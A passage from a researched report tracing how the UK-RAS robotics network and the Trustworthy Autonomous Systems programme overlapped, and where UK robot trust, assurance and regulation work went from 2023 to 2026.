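Richardson is the clearest example of someone with a role in both bodies. RoboticsTomorrow's *EPSRC UK-RAS Network Launches Key Whitepaper* (2022) still named him as chair of UK-RAS in July 2022, when the verifiability node was more than a year and a half old. He could easily have carried ideas between them, but his name on a paper does not show that he did.

Fisher played a large part in TAS but had only a slight connection to UK-RAS. The University of Liverpool lists among his awards an EPSRC grant called "UK-RAS New Capital Investment", which ran from October 2016 to March 2017. Capital grants pay for equipment and do not give the holder a say in running the network. According to the University of Manchester, Fisher also belonged to EPSRC's Strategic Advisory Network, so he advised the organisation that funded UK-RAS and managed TAS.

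Hastie led the trust node and also directed the doctoral centre in robotics that Heriot-Watt ran with Edinburgh. UK-RAS's official tasks included coordinating such centres, so the post connected Hastie with the network's work, though it was not a position in the network. Michael Mistry, who directed the centre for Edinburgh, helped to organise the UK-RAS group on legged robots. British robotics is a small field, and people in one body often had colleagues in the other.

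### Convening, advice and training

The two bodies overlapped more in what they did for other people. Both brought researchers together, though on different scales. *Prof Robert Richardson (co-I)*, a profile from his time as chair, puts UK-RAS at 30 universities and more than 2,500 members. In 2021 Middleton counted over 130 researchers at more than 20 universities in TAS. UK-RAS covered the whole of robotics, while TAS also included lawyers, psychologists and others who might never have joined a robotics network, so neither could have replaced the other.

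The division of work on policy was less clear. UK-RAS had given evidence to Parliament on verification and ethics, and its task groups were supposed to influence policy. The hub wanted to work with government on assurance and to help "formulate policy", according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham experts join drive to develop trustworthy autonomous systems*. An official with a question about the safety of care robots could reasonably have gone to either body. From 2020 the hub had the stronger claim to advise, because it could draw on research that its own programme funded.

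The two bodies' work overlapped most clearly in training. In September 2021, two months after the UK-RAS white paper on skills, the hub's Syllabus Lab held a workshop on what engineers of trustworthy systems need to learn. Naiseh, Bentley and the hub's director, Ramchurn, reported the results in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (2022). Forty experts came to the opening session, but only 14 stayed to help design a curriculum. They recommended more teaching across disciplines and more diversity in the workforce, and listed skills ranging from programming and risk assessment to communication and understanding the law.

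Naiseh and colleagues cited the UK-RAS white paper and criticised it for concentrating too much on technical skills. This seems a little harsh, since the white paper also dealt with training managers and with people from diverse backgrounds. It covered the whole workforce, while the Syllabus Lab focused mainly on the people who design and build the systems. Still, the hub's staff had read the network's work, found it insufficient and started their own. Since the hub and the network had the same funder, it would have made sense for them to do at least some of this work together.

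Both bodies also had podcasts. The hub's was *Living with AI*, and UK-RAS's was *Robot Talk*, which Robohub carried.

### The four open issues of 2019

The 2019 UK-RAS Network paper ended with four open issues, and TAS researchers later worked on all of them to some extent. This does not prove that they got the issues from UK-RAS. The assurance issue had come from the York programme, and many people were writing about the ethics of AI by 2019. A citation, like the one in the Syllabus Lab's paper, is much better evidence that work passed from one body to the other.

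Computational Agent Responsibility, which the Autonomy and Verification Network lists among its own projects, is the TAS project closest to the question of whether a robot can be a moral agent. UKRI had offered up to four grants for research on responsibility, so this may be the fourth funded project, alongside those of Lars Kunze, Shannon Vallor and Ibrahim Habli. The researchers wanted an account of responsibility that philosophers could defend and engineers could verify, and hoped that machines could use their responsibilities to decide what to do. For example, a hospital robot might treat keeping a corridor clear as its responsibility. Success would not settle whether developers may hand moral responsibility over to a robot, because a robot can keep track of a duty without deserving blame when it fails.

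The verifiability and functionality nodes both worked on assurance, which is the closest match of the four. They were looking for better methods, whereas the UK-RAS authors had also asked what a regulator should do in the meantime about a system that might help people but can't yet be adequately assured. Better methods would make that question come up less often, but they would not answer it.

Habli's responsibility assurance case and the roadmap's advice to map responsibilities are both relevant to the ethics of organisations, because they would help a company show who answers for a particular system. The 2019 authors had wanted a broader framework for the ethical governance of the whole company.

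The question of who should decide whether a system's benefits justify its risks has the weakest match in the TAS nodes' research. The governance node's research on how to regulate autonomous systems is relevant, and the functionality node's interest in continuous certification applies to the UK-RAS example of a car that learns from other cars. An inspector with the right tools might be able to confirm that the car's new behaviour is safe, but the owner might still want to refuse it. Whether the owner should have that right is a political question that verification cannot answer.

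## Where trust and safety work went, 2023 to 2026

Going by their start dates and the lengths UKRI set, the TAS nodes were funded until the end of April 2024, the hub until the end of May and the responsibility projects until the end of June. Extensions may have changed some of these dates.

### The 2024 showcase

In March 2024, shortly before funding ended, the hub held a two-day event in London to celebrate the programme's achievements. The hub's booklet for the event, *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists 26 exhibits and a series of talks on health, transport, defence, energy, the arts and regulation. Michael Boniface of Southampton, the programme's impact director, said TAS had shown how autonomous systems can improve lives, make society more inclusive and help the economy. Sarvapali Ramchurn, the hub's director, was more cautious and called the event "a window into the early results".

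Ramchurn's description fits the booklet better. The booklet mostly explains what the exhibits were for, with little about what happened when people used them. For example, DAISY, a system in which a robot helps assess patients in emergency departments, "aims to reduce" overcrowding and doctors' workload. Another exhibit advertised a framework to "quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems". A year earlier, the verifiability node had called verification very expensive and had not yet built its planned store of verified components.

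Two exhibits at the showcase, both called Mind the Gap, were the closest in subject to the 2019 UK-RAS paper. Their researchers wanted people who are accountable for an autonomous system, in a hospital or on the road, to have enough knowledge and control to meet that responsibility. The paper's ship captain, who is on shore with too many vessels to watch, lacks both. Zoë Porter, who co-wrote the paper, spoke in a showcase session on who is responsible for AI in healthcare.

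Speakers at the celebration came from the government's science department, the Military Aviation Authority and the Law Commission, so the programme had the attention of some people who write or enforce rules. It is harder to tell from the event whether the programme changed any rules. UKRI planned to evaluate the Strategic Priorities Fund, which paid for TAS, and an independent evaluation would be much better evidence than anything the programme published about itself.

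### UK-RAS after 2023

EPSRC had meanwhile given UK-RAS another grant, UK-RAS+, which ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026. The University of Manchester lists three aims for it: to strengthen fundamental research at a low "technology readiness level" (still far from a finished product), to connect British researchers with networks abroad and influence policy worldwide, and to help early-career researchers become leading academics.

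Trust and safety is not one of the three aims, though all of them leave room for it. For example, a new way of verifying robots would count as fundamental research. EPSRC may have seen no need for more, because it was still paying for TAS when UK-RAS+ started and had just begun to support a second large programme on trustworthy AI. This is a guess, as the grant description does not explain how UK-RAS chose its aims.

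Robert Richardson has stepped down as chair. BrIAS's *Barry Lennox*, an undated profile from a Brussels research institute, lists Lennox, a specialist in nuclear robotics at Manchester, as chair. Lennox was already on the network's executive committee in 2019, according to Robotics Tomorrow, and directed RAIN, the nuclear robotics hub that published the guide to verification. The network therefore has a chair who knows trust and safety well, although its grant does not give it a specific role in that work. University of Manchester's *Centre for Robotics and AI* describes the university as the lead partner of UK-RAS and puts "Trustworthy Robotics and AI" at the centre of the university's research.

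It is unclear whether EPSRC has funded the network again since UK-RAS+ was due to end in September 2026.

Richardson now leads a related scheme, UKRAS STEPS, which offers secondments, training and mentoring to technicians who build and look after robots in university laboratories. The University of Leeds' *Groundbreaking robotics platform for Research Technicians wins £2 million UKRI fund* says the scheme has £2 million and copies the way UK-RAS operates. It puts the network's membership at 37 universities, up from 28 in 2019. Some of these technicians manage health and safety when researchers test drones outdoors, so better training could make trials safer, but the scheme does not fund research on trust.

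### Responsible Ai UK

The second programme on trustworthy AI grew out of a call that UKRI prepared in November 2022, when TAS still had more than a year to run. In its equality assessment for the call, UKRI said it wanted a single investment, across disciplines and sectors, to advance "responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". The call extended beyond autonomous machines such as driverless cars, and would also have covered, for example, a program that helps an employer choose between job applicants.

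UKRI said the call built on its earlier review of AI and on discussions with the Alan Turing Institute, EPSRC's advisory groups and current grant holders, among others. The grant holders may have included TAS researchers, but the assessment does not mention the programme, so it is weak evidence that UKRI meant the new investment to continue TAS.

The people involved are stronger evidence of continuity. The investment became Responsible Ai UK (RAi UK), which started in May 2023 with £35 million, slightly more than TAS had received. Its chief executive is Ramchurn, who was still directing the TAS hub when the showcase took place ten months later. Prokar Dasgupta of King's College London, who introduced the showcase's health session, chairs RAi UK's working group on health and social care.

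Many of the same people helped to look back on TAS. Responsible Ai UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, draws on a review of earlier projects and a workshop in April 2025. Of the 46 participants it lists, 22 came from Southampton, Nottingham or King's College London, the three universities that ran the hub. Lars Kunze, who had led one of the TAS responsibility projects, and John McDermid, who co-wrote the 2019 UK-RAS paper, both took part. People from both earlier bodies therefore discussed what to do next, although attending the workshop did not make them members of RAi UK.

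The white paper finds broad agreement that trustworthy AI should be, for instance, fair, transparent and open to human oversight. These principles are difficult to put into daily practice, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare. General tools for detecting bias or explaining decisions often do not produce the evidence regulators need to certify a system. Checking a system also takes a lot of manual work, and small companies often cannot afford the audits.

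Engineers call the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work safely its operational design domain. A delivery robot's might be dry pavements in daylight. Engineers can test the robot in those conditions and forbid its use in others. Responsible Ai UK reports significant progress with this approach for conventional machine learning. It works badly for large general-purpose models because people use them for too many things to list the conditions in advance. Assurance therefore became harder when the work moved from autonomous machines, which have particular jobs in particular places, to AI in general.

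The paper also calls for "entirely new verification and validation methods" for complex neural networks. UK-RAS had raised this problem with MPs in 2016. Nine years later, after TAS had ended, researchers close to the programme still regarded much of it as unsolved. The systems have changed a great deal since 2016, so this does not mean TAS failed.

The white paper also touches on machines that keep learning after verification and on accident investigation, two concerns Alan Winfield raised in his evidence to the same MPs. It reports that defence and security organisations strictly forbid systems to learn during operation. This keeps the verification valid, but the system can't improve from experience until its developers update it. On accidents, the white paper finds that AI still has no robust process for recording and learning from failures, and recommends that government publish the results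 of all its AI trials, including failed ones.

The white paper says that involving eventual users and experts in the field led to more trustworthy and usable systems, as in the TAS hub's projects. It gives no figures for this, and its lead organisation has the same head as the hub, so it cannot count as an outside assessment. Its criticism is more convincing because it goes against the authors' interest. They say that getting the methods of TAS and similar programmes in France and Germany into large-scale industrial use "remains a significant challenge". They also ask how to create "a sustained, international equivalent" of the hub, which suggests that they saw a gap after it closed.

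### Regulators and robot companies

RAi UK covers robots only as one kind of AI among many. The National RAS Regulations, Standards and Ethics Committee is the body that deals most directly with robot safety, and it brings together organisations that can approve, stop or buy robots. The University of Birmingham's *National RAS (Robotics and Autonomous Systems) Regulations Standards and Ethics Committee Workshop* lists 16 members, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Civil Aviation Authority, the medicines regulator, the British Standards Institution, the Ministry of Defence, Network Rail and Heathrow.

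Panos Stavrakakis of the Health and Safety Executive and Howard Chapman of the National Nuclear Laboratory co-chair the committee. Its academic lead, Samia Nefti-Meziani, directs the Birmingham Robotics Institute and helps lead UKRAS STEPS, so the committee has at least one personal link to the UK-RAS community. None of the named leaders had a prominent role in TAS.

Innovate UK paid for a workshop at which about fifty people worked on the committee's mandate. They wanted "pro-innovation" regulation and assurance, and drew on the experience of more than 100 people and organisations that had tried to deploy robots. The committee also supports the government's plans to encourage innovation through regulation and public procurement. Its work therefore partly aims to make approval easier. This is compatible with safety if delays come from unclear or duplicated rules, but less so if they occur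 because nobody can yet show that a system is safe.

The committee is more modest than the separate AI regulator that MPs heard about in 2016. Existing regulators still oversee their own industries and compare what they have learned. This should suit robots fairly well, because a nuclear inspection robot and a surgical robot can do very different kinds of harm, even if engineers verify their software in similar ways.

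Robot companies have complained about regulation too. *Mapping the Innovation and Commercialisation Infrastructure for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Salihu, Jibril and colleagues, 2026), a study of the industry for Innovate UK, included interviews with seven businesses and three experts. Interviewees described regulators as slow and risk-averse, especially at sea. Companies that make robots for dismantling nuclear sites found regulation more manageable, perhaps because they had designed their development around it from the start. Ten interviews is a small sample, and companies have an interest in faster approval. Still, the nuclear example supports the 2019 UK-RAS paper's argument that designers should deal with safety before a machine goes into use.

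Salihu and colleagues' study helps explain why TAS methods might have trouble reaching industry, although it did not evaluate TAS itself. They identified 76 organisations that support robotics in Britain, including laboratories, funders and industry networks. Two-thirds of the physical facilities do only research, or research and early product development. Far fewer let a company demonstrate a nearly finished robot. Most of the 2,141 robotics businesses they found have fewer than ten employees, and a firm that small would struggle to pay for a long testing programme on its own.

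### Government advice and the adoption hubs

From 2019 the Robotics Growth Partnership advised the government on robotics. Its co-chairs were David Lane, director of the Edinburgh Centre of Robotics, and Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado. Chris Skidmore, the minister who announced TAS, appointed them, according to the Edinburgh centre's *Centre Director to co-lead government initiative to scale-up robotics sector*. Members of the centre later won two of the six TAS nodes. Sabine Hauert of Bristol, who presented TAS research on robot swarms at the 2024 showcase, also served on the partnership.

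The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) replaced the partnership with a Robotics Advisory Group and began recruiting for it in October 2025. In *Robotics Advisory Group*, DSIT asked for 8 to 12 unpaid experts who could give one or two hours a month. The group now has 18 members and is led by Izzy Webb of DSIT and Jenny Read of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. DSIT wants it to advise on robotics policy, provide technical insight and challenge the government.

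The group's remit does not mention safety or assurance. It could raise them as policy matters, but its members come mostly from companies, trade bodies and universities, and none is a regulator. Nefti-Meziani belongs to both this group and the national committee, and can tell each about the other's work. Nobody sits on the group as a representative of UK-RAS or TAS, so the network has less of a formal voice there than its 2023 grant description, which emphasises support for policymakers, might suggest.

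The government's largest recent announcement on robotics was about getting people to use it. On 9 October 2026 it launched a £40 million network of Robotics Adoption Hubs. That is more than UKRI spent on the whole of TAS, without adjusting for inflation. The hubs will advise businesses and public services on which robots to buy and let them watch the machines at work. Locations include Newcastle, Milton Keynes, Lincoln and South Wales. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Brits to benefit from faster recovery from surgeries and better harvests* (2026) mentions safety, along with productivity, as something that new technology can improve. This refers to the effect of robots on workplaces rather than to checking whether the robots themselves are safe.

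Ministers had also changed their explanation of what holds robots back. In 2019 they blamed public distrust, but in 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the problem was that businesses "don't know where to start". An advice service is a reasonable response, provided the advisers can tell a business when a robot is not ready.

At least one of Innovate UK's eight robotics hubs, chosen from 76 applications, plans to cover safety. Bristol Robotics Laboratory leads the South West hub, which has £7.2 million of public money and £2.6 million from its partners. Arthur Richards, who leads the project, said its advice would range from the design and purchase of robots to "their safety and cybersecurity", according to the University of Bristol's *New £9.8 million robotics hub to benefit South West businesses*.

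The two older bodies are also most closely connected through the Bristol hub. Richards sat on the UK-RAS executive committee in 2019. Kunze, formerly of the TAS responsibility project, is now a professor of robot safety at the University of the West of England and co-director of the laboratory, although the University of Bristol does not say whether he will work on the hub. The hub expects to be fully open by January 2027.
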